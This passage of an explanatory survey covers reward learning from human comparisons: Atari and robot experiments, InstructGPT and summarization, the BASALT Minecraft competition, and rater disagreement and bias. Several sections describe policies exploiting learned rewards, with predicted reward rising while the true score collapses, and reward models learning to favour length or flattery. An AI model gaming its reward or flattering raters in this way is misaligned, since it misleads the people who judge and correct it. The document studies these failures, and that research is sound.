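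The plots also show that a high training loss can be misleading. Enduro's reward model seemed to fit its labels worst, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value. Enduro awards points continuously, so the synthetic rater often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The reward model missed these tiny differences but learned the events that matter, such as crashes. Its predictions tracked the score closely, and the policy played well.

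Human labels gave a similar result in Qbert. Over 25 steps, the learned reward did not reflect whether the player had coloured one block or two, but over 1,000 steps it matched the score well. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the reward learned from human labels did not match the score even over long stretches, and the policies scored clearly worse than with synthetic labels. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Random mistakes explain part of the shortfall in Montezuma's Revenge, which was unusually sensitive to them. The rest seems to come from the fourth cause.

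### How helpful raters created traps

The contractors were told to judge only what happened in each clip, but they also tried to steer the policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy could sometimes get more of the learned reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

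They also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy got stuck repeating the same pointless behaviour, even though one would expect the preference to help in games where a policy struggles to find its first points. The likely reason is that the reward model scored each moment from the last few frames, with no record of earlier behaviour. A rater who approves of a step towards a door wants the character to go on and open it, but the reward model learns only that such a moment is good. The policy can then collect that reward repeatedly without reaching the door.

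This kind of steering had helped in the Ant task, where raters rewarded standing upright. The difference may be that an upright robot is in a better position at every moment, so rewarding it repeatedly does no harm, while approaching a door helps only if the character eventually goes through it. Developers therefore can't assume that well-meant hints from raters will improve the learned reward. Demonstrations were a more reliable way to guide exploration.

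### Training on a frozen reward model

Normally, the reward model and the policy are trained together. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This should have been easier, since the new policy had a fully trained reward model from the start.

In no game did the new policy do significantly better than under the normal procedure. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to learned rewards that match the true reward over a long stretch but arrive slightly too early or too late, a difference in timing that a policy can exploit in some games. Researchers later studied the same kind of overoptimization in language models.

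Continued labelling prevented this. Once an exploit became common in the policy's behaviour, it showed up in the clips, the rater marked it as worse, and the reward model changed. The true score still dropped temporarily at times while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the exploits persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

A policy that does well under the normal procedure is weak evidence that its final reward model is good, because the policy trained on a long series of reward models, each corrected for the policy's behaviour at the time. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot and synthetic labels. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original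 policy, but new policies trained on its frozen reward model performed worse. With longer training, nearly all the labelled clips showed skilled running, and the researchers suspect that the reward model therefore gave little useful guidance to new policies that were still falling over.

In a second test, a policy had to stay in a particular one of two rooms. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the other room and sometimes predicted high rewards there by accident. Some new policies went there for these rewards and scored almost nothing. Averaging five reward models fixed this because their accidental high predictions tended to cancel out. Both environments are very simple, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that the same remedies would work in larger ones.

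A reward model that predicts preferences very accurately can still produce a bad policy when all its labels come from a fixed set of clips. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons derived from the true reward of three robot tasks. The models picked the better behaviour in 93 to 98 percent of new pairs. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving it further in that direction was good. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and succeeded 60 percent of the time, against 99 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. In a task where the robot had to scratch an itch, the rates were 1 percent and 97 percent.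 In all three tasks, the reward model scored the policy trained on it above the one trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in how the policy was trained.

### Less perfect synthetic raters

Synthetic raters became the usual way to test new methods because they answer instantly and cost nothing. But a method tuned on their perfect answers may not work well with human ones. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of four simulated-robot tasks with several kinds of flawed synthetic rater. One picks the wrong clip 10 percent of the time, one chooses at random with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, and one gives more weight to the end of each clip. Others declare ties between similar clips or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. Where possible, the benchmark divides a policy's average return by that of a policy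 trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

The two methods tested did fairly well with correct labels, but often did badly when some labels were wrong. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this drop. On a hard four-legged walking task, the methods even did better with ties and skipped pairs than with a rater who always picked the clip with the higher total reward.

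Recent direct comparisons of synthetic and human labels gave results much like those of 2017. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones over a set of simulated-robot tasks. Scores on most tasks hardly changed, but the score on one walking task fell from 108 to 91. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) argue in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that tests with real people are essential because the ranking of methods can change when people, rather than a program, provide the labels.

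### From games to tasks without a score

In the frozen runs, the failure was visible only in the hidden score. A developer working on a task without such a score would have seen the predicted reward rise and might have mistaken this for success.

The human raters in these games also had an easier job than raters of open-ended work. Their instructions came close to stating the score in words. For one walking robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Atari raters played each game for five minutes first and received a short list of good and bad events. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for using too much force at the joints from the true reward of the robot tasks, because raters can't see force in a video. The experiments show that people can apply a simple rule to short clips well enough to train a policy. They are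 much weaker evidence on whether people can judge the quality of a summary, because nobody has written a rule for that and some faults are invisible without checking the source.

Synthetic raters normally choose by partial return, so good results with their labels can't show that people choose this way too.

The score is also not always the right standard for judging the raters. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, each shown with its true total score. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring robot looked clumsy. These choices are errors when measured against the score, but they may be exactly what the volunteers wanted. If somebody can write the true reward down, one way to separate errors from preferences is to teach it to raters in advance while hiding it from the learner, as Hatgis-Kessell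 and colleagues did.

Christiano and colleagues also trained a few behaviours that had no score. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro policy to stay level with other cars. The Enduro policy did this for much of each episode but did worse when the background changed. The researchers supplied all these comparisons themselves, and their evidence that the training worked was a set of videos.

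## How were learned rewards extended to tasks that have no score?

Most later projects measured success by the win rate, so that the result would not depend on the researchers' own impressions. Raters compare the trained policy's output with a baseline's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the policy's. These projects therefore use human judgments twice, first to fit the reward model and then to test the policy.

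Learned rewards have worked well for writing but much less well for long tasks in Minecraft, where they contributed almost nothing to the best entries in two competitions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Language models used to learn summarization mainly by imitating summaries that people had written. Imitation training doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, because both depart from the reference text. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and it was also a poor guide to quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that ROUGE agreed with raters in about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

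They worked with 123,169 posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added a short summary of their own. A good summary, by their definition, faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read the post itself. After a first round of imitation, training had three steps:

1. Raters compared two summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the current policy, the imitation-trained model, the original poster and several baselines.
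2. A reward model learned to predict the raters' choices. It started as a copy of the imitation-trained model.
3. The policy trained on the reward model's score with PPO, and a KL penalty kept it close to the imitation-trained model.

Stiennon and colleagues repeated these steps in large batches. An earlier project had collected labels continuously and produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers considered fairly poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking that the raters' choices matched their own. They collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of rating. Reading a post and two summaries takes much longer than watching two short Atari clips.

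Raters then compared the finished policies' summaries with the original posters' summaries. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 percent of the time, while an imitation-trained model ten times its size won 43 percent. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70 percent of the time, partly because it had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate to roughly 65 percent. Raters gave 45 percent of its summaries the top mark on a seven-point scale, compared with 20 percent for the imitation-trained model of the same size and 23 percent for the original posters.

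The policy had trained only on Reddit posts, but it summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries used about half as many words. This suggests the reward model had learned something more general than the habits of Reddit users.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this more directly by asking raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84.1 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves nearly every word in place, the model still picked the correct version 97.2 percent of the time. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6 percent of the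 time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

The experiment does not show whether raters' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them. The raters could have used those thousands of hours to write excellent summaries for the model to imitate, but the researchers could not afford to collect such a dataset as a baseline.

### From one task to any instruction

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same procedure to the prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into its language models. About 57 percent of these prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 percent were for classification and question answering, which are easier to check automatically. The researchers started with GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text, and called the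 result InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these responses. The contractors also ranked responses to about 33,000 other prompts from best to worst, and a reward model was trained on these rankings. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was then trained with PPO on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

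Each ranking covered between 4 and 9 responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap, because every response appears in $K-1$ pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the model scored each response only once. They used reward models with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

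Training on the reward made the policy worse on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text greatly reduced these declines without making the responses less popular with raters.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt that included examples of following instructions. They also preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT outputs contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Tests for social bias showed no significant improvement.

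These win rates combine the effects of imitation and the learned reward. A better test of the learned reward is to compare InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated the contractors' responses. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of those comparisons, so the reward model added a great deal beyond imitation. But the reward model also drew on many more prompts and human judgments than the imitation stage did, so, as with summaries, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra data.

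The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. They also prioritized helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the win rates measure something slightly different from what the reward model learned. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but Ouyang and colleagues had recruited both groups through the same companies. Contractors in the first group agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

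### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

A language model completes a summary in a few dozen steps, and a rater can read the whole thing. A Minecraft player acts 20 times a second for several minutes. The BASALT competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022, set four such tasks, which its organizers chose because they expected a reward for them to be hard to write. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the instructions for 2022, which come to roughly this:

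- **Find a cave.** Starting on a plain, look for a cave and end the episode once inside. Digging down from the surface is against the rules. The limit is 3 minutes.
- **Make a waterfall.** Starting in the mountains with a bucket of water, build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and end the episode. The last image counts as a photograph. The limit is 5 minutes.
- **Pen animals.** Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it. The pen needs a gate, and the village must come to no harm. The limit is 5 minutes.
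- **Build a village house.** Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without damaging anything, then give a short tour of it. The limit is 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps.

A program with access to the game's internal data could probably count the animals in a pen, but it is much harder to see how it would check that a waterfall is beautiful or that a house suits its village.

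The organizers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but they allowed almost any method, including handwritten code. Shah and colleagues called this approach "no-holds-barred" in their proposal. The main restriction was that teams could not extract extra information from the game. The organizers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks and a baseline policy that imitated them. They also retrained the leading entries from the teams' own code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. During those ten hours, a team's program could show contractors videos and ask them questions.

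### How paired videos become a rating

The organizers ran every entry in the same set of new Minecraft worlds and recorded videos of the runs. For each match, they picked two entries, one task and one world, and a rater chose the better of the two videos or called a draw.

A rating system called TrueSkill turned the matches into scores. It describes each entry with a bell curve, whose centre $\mu$ is the current estimate of the entry's skill and whose width $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about it. Performance also varies from match to match, with a spread $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the chance that A beats B is

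$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 for equal skills and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that it gives each entry one skill for all its videos, while a reward model scores every video separately.

After a match, the winner's estimate goes up and the loser's goes down, and both move more if the result was surprising. Each change is also proportional to $\sigma^2$, so if a new entry's $\sigma$ is four times its opponent's, its estimate moves 16 times as far. In the Elo system, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser drops, and ratings have no measure of uncertainty.

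For each of the four tasks, the organizers subtracted the average rating of all entries from each entry's rating and divided by the standard deviation. The final score was the average of the four results. They never divided by less than 1, because otherwise tiny differences would look large on a task where all the entries performed similarly. This happened on the house task in 2021, when every team scored between −0.12 and 0.18. Each score depends on the other entries, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

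### What the winning teams used

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that three teams finished well ahead of the others. KAIROS scored 0.67, obsidian 0.61 and NotYourRL 0.55, while the baseline scored −0.21. The gaps between the three were so small that a second evaluation might have ranked them differently.

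KAIROS wrote a program that switched between subtasks. One neural network, trained on about 82,000 images that people had labelled, recognized twelve kinds of scene, such as caves and mountains. A second network had learned to walk around by imitation, and the team scripted most of the rest by hand. KAIROS came first because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, as its results on the other three tasks were close to average. Obsidian relied entirely on imitation, using a network with memory of earlier moments. After placing the water, its policy stayed nearby and ended the episode, while similar policies without memory tended to wander off.

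NotYourRL came closest to the Atari method. The team trained a reward model on pairs of clips but had no time to collect human judgments, so a program labelled the pairs with simple rules. The rules always ranked a human player's clip above the policy's, the policy's above a random player's, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. Training on its rewards did not visibly improve the policy, so the team submitted a policy trained by imitation instead. The clips in each pair probably differed too obviously to teach the model much about the task. A model could score well on such pairs by recognizing how people move, for example, without learning what a good animal pen looks like.

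None of the top teams used the ten hours of human feedback, so the 2021 results don't show how well a reward learned from human comparisons would have done.

For 2022, the organizers gave teams VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned general Minecraft skills from videos of people playing. They hoped teams would fine-tune it with human feedback. This time, the ratings also covered two human experts and a policy that acted at random. The final dataset, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published in *BEDD*, contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 raters, who spent 273 hours on them. The table shows average ratings over the four tasks.

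| Entry | Method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, image detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with adjustments by hand | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward learned from human comparisons | −0.36 |
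| KABasalt | Imitation, with a learned reward as the aim | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the player walks around, finds a target and does something there. The team fine-tuned VPT to walk around and trained detectors on about 26,000 labelled images to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. It scripted much of the rest, including fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and doors. GoUp won by a wide margin on the waterfall and house tasks, but UniTeam beat it at finding caves.

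The raters also answered more specific questions about each pair of videos. GoUp produced a waterfall nearly as reliably as the human experts, but did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good photograph. Its scripts could handle the part of the task that is easy to define, but a learned reward would have been most useful for the location and the photograph.

KAIROS did train with a learned reward in 2022. Raters compared videos of its policy, and the team fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to their choices and trained the policy on this reward while it continued to imitate the recordings. KAIROS came ninth, with a rating too close to the baseline's to tell whether the learned reward had helped or hurt. KABasalt planned something similar but mainly got VPT to work with existing reinforcement-learning software, so its rating is even weaker evidence about learned rewards. The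 competition's advisers gave both teams research prizes for following its intent.

The winning teams in both years therefore owed their success to imitation, image recognition and hand-written code, not to rewards learned from human comparisons. This is at most weak evidence that learned rewards can't work in Minecraft, because the budget for human feedback was only ten hours. The comparisons in the *BEDD* dataset took over five minutes each. At that speed, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons, or fewer than 30 per task, compared with 5,500 for one Atari game. Teams could have saved time by using shorter clips and by not asking for the written justifications that the dataset's raters had to give, but even at one minute per comparison they would have collected only 150 per task.

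The lack of a score also slowed development. An Atari researcher can change a method and see within hours whether the score went up, but a BASALT team had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped. The 2021 competition had a public leaderboard based on few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

Both human experts were far ahead of every entry on every task. The experts were members of the research team, and the ratings cover only systems from 2022, so the gap does not show how newer systems would compare with ordinary players. Raters called many comparisons draws, from 28 percent on the cave task to 44 percent on the animal pen task, mostly because entries were hard to tell apart on the more difficult tasks.

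### Reward models for robot video

Robot tasks such as folding a towel or pouring nuts onto a plate also have no score. Many robot developers now use a vision-language model as the reward model, giving it a video and a written instruction and getting back a score. Unlike the reward models for Atari, one model is meant to cover many tasks and robots. Another difference is that its training labels come mostly from automatic rules or other AI models, and developers use people's judgments mainly to test it.

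In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate robot videos from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot videos show successes, so they created failures by pairing successful videos with instructions for a different task or by cutting them off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 videos with scores that people had checked. Their larger model did best, with an average error of 0.67 points.

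They also used this model to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts with each source of reward.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward produced most of the improvement that a person's judgments did, though the gap on the drawer task was only two successes in 20 attempts.

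Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, brought back comparisons without asking people to make new ones. Their program ranks a successful video above a failed one, a video of the right task above one of the wrong task, and a normal video above one that partly runs backwards. These pairs let the model learn from failed attempts, for which nobody had recorded the robot's progress. They tested whether the model's scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Training only on progress through successful videos gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, or about 82 percent of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. As a reward for a real robot, the model raised the success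 rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent in under 45 minutes, while RoboReward reached 55 percent. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

Telling success from failure is easier than judging how well a robot did something. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three other reward models in *Position* (2026), using videos that people had scored from 0 to 100. For picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with the human ranking on 72 to 77 percent of pairs. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed on only 52 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high rewards.

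Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in the training data. They also criticize a common test that checks whether the predicted reward rises steadily through a successful video. A model could pass this test by tracking elapsed time. The large gains in robot training came from tasks such as opening a drawer, where success is easy to see. There is less reason to expect such gains where the models barely do better than guessing.

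Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, directly measured Spearman's correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They used 1,000 examples from a test set that covers both robot performance and answers to questions about the videos. Their model reached 0.42 when it scored one example at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. RoboReward reached 0.38 and 0.49, respectively.

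Comparisons also matched human judgment better than single scores for the other models Wang and colleagues tested. They had used an AI model to label their training data both ways, and the two kinds of label contradicted each other on about 20 percent of pairs. They trusted the comparisons and changed the scores to fit. For example, if the video that won the comparison had a score of 2 and the other had a 3, they gave both the average of 2.5, rounded up to 3.

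## How noisy are human judgments, and why?

Reward models and win rates both depend on raters' choices, and raters often disagree. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of 72.6 percent for the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3 percent for a second group who had supplied none of that data. Stiennon and colleagues had written their own definition of a good summary, but they still agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of summary comparisons.

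How often raters agree depends on what they are judging. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, raters agreed on 70 percent of comparisons about helpfulness and 86 percent about harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four raters judged each pair, and agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across task categories.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. On the remaining quarter or so, one group had a preference and the other called a tie.

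### Correcting for chance

Two people who flip coins agree on half of all two-way choices, so 73 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. With $p_o = 0.73$ and $p_e = 0.5$, kappa is 0.46. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends chance-corrected statistics over raw percentages. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for several raters who all judge the same items, and Krippendorff's alpha for raters who each judge only some of the items. When raters also mark how much better a response is, a weighted kappa can weight each disagreement by the square of its size.

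Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated weighted kappa for two datasets whose individual labels had not been public, and got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Three to five raters judged each pair in HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

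These values are low, yet Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for similar data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but they also filtered the labels before calculating kappa. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, they used only the three most similar labels on each pair and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second response. Removing the two labels that favoured the first response raises kappa, even though the raters are no more consistent than before.

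High agreement can also come from instructions that are too rigid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who used detailed rules to make raters agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters agreed, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked, and ten of them judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. They repeated their choice 74 percent of the time when they had first called the response "much better", compared with 59 percent for "slightly better".

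With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The count is also strict, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted. If people repeat their own choices only about two thirds of the time, lasting differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement between raters.

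### What 73 percent agreement implies

Suppose each pair has a better response, and each rater picks it with probability $p$, independently of the other rater. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Each rater is then right about 84 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would match only 84 percent of single labels, because the other 16 percent are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other raters. Since two raters agree almost exactly 72.4 percent of the time, the same assumptions imply that the models picked the better response about as often as a single rater did.

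The estimate assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that all raters agree on 46 percent of pairs and choose at random on the other 54 percent. Raters still agree 73 percent of the time (46 plus half of 54), but even a perfect model can match only 73 percent of labels. If raters answer independently, any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between 73 and 84 percent. So from the agreement rate alone, we can't tell whether a reward model with 72 percent accuracy is 1 point below its ceiling or 12.

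The estimate also fails when raters share the same error. If every rater believes the same fluent falsehood, agreement on that pair is 100 percent and every label is wrong. When raters want different things, no single response is right for all of them, so the causes of disagreement matter as much as the amount.

### Slips and inattention

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a technique from psychology to test how closely raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer, which said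 that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

This result suggests that a rater who clicked on the wrong response by accident would often not notice, even when asked to give reasons. It doesn't show how often such accidents happen, because Wu made the swaps on purpose. The swaps were also hard to spot because the page did not show the two responses side by side. In a later questionnaire, some people described swaps that they had not reported at the time.

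Inattention can cause systematic errors as well as random ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired raters may fall back on a rule such as "longer is better". *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the more general possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session push labels in a consistent direction.

### Pairs that are nearly equal

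Even careful raters will disagree about two responses of almost the same quality. Such pairs are common in RLHF because both responses often come from the same policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired raters 38 percent of the time on a task about positive sentiment and 46 percent of the time on summaries, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Among Stiennon and colleagues' raters, agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent.

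With text, nobody can independently measure how close two responses are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) therefore analysed a visual task in which the experimenters had set the difference. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A curve fitted to all their choices puts their accuracy at about 76 percent when the bars were one step apart and 97 percent when they were three steps apart. Errors became rarer as the gap grew, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But people differed a lot, with individual curves at one step ranging from 61 percent for the least sensitive person to 94 percent for the most sensitive.

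### Real differences in what people want

Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs to find out why raters disagreed. The table shows how often the main causes appeared, and a pair could have more than one.

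| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could easily disagree about which response is better.

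Mistakes in the responses played a part in only a minority of cases, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not rater error. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their kappa was just under 0.6 when they labelled the same pairs separately. A stronger test would have the same people judge the same pairs again later, since a real preference for short answers should persist. Widely used datasets rarely include such repeats, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

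### Biases that raters share

Although individuals disagree about length, raters as a group lean towards longer responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), raters preferred an RLHF policy's summaries to those of an imitation-trained model 73 percent of the time. The RLHF summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters against 132. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length and got 61 percent, so about half of the policy's lead over an even split was linked to length. In conversations, the same adjustment lowered the win rate only from 64 to 61 percent. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding, so some of the preference for length may be reasonable.

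*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found the same bias in training data. In 14 common preference datasets, the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and still reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that raters also tend to favour responses that fit their own beliefs, which would train a reward model to score flattery highly. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, lists flattery among the known biases, along with a tendency to judge a response by its opening words. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers to it, since another rater has less reason to favour an answer for agreeing with the prompt. Xing adds that a confident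 tone is also quicker to notice than accuracy.

People are often unaware of such influences. Wu recalls an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. The influence of position is easy to deal with, because software can shuffle the order of responses. Shuffling doesn't remove the influence of length and confidence, because they are part of the response itself.

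### Which errors average out

If each rater is right 84 percent of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right about 93 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 97 percent. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, close to the figure of about 79 percent that a simple model of independent, evenly spread errors predicts.

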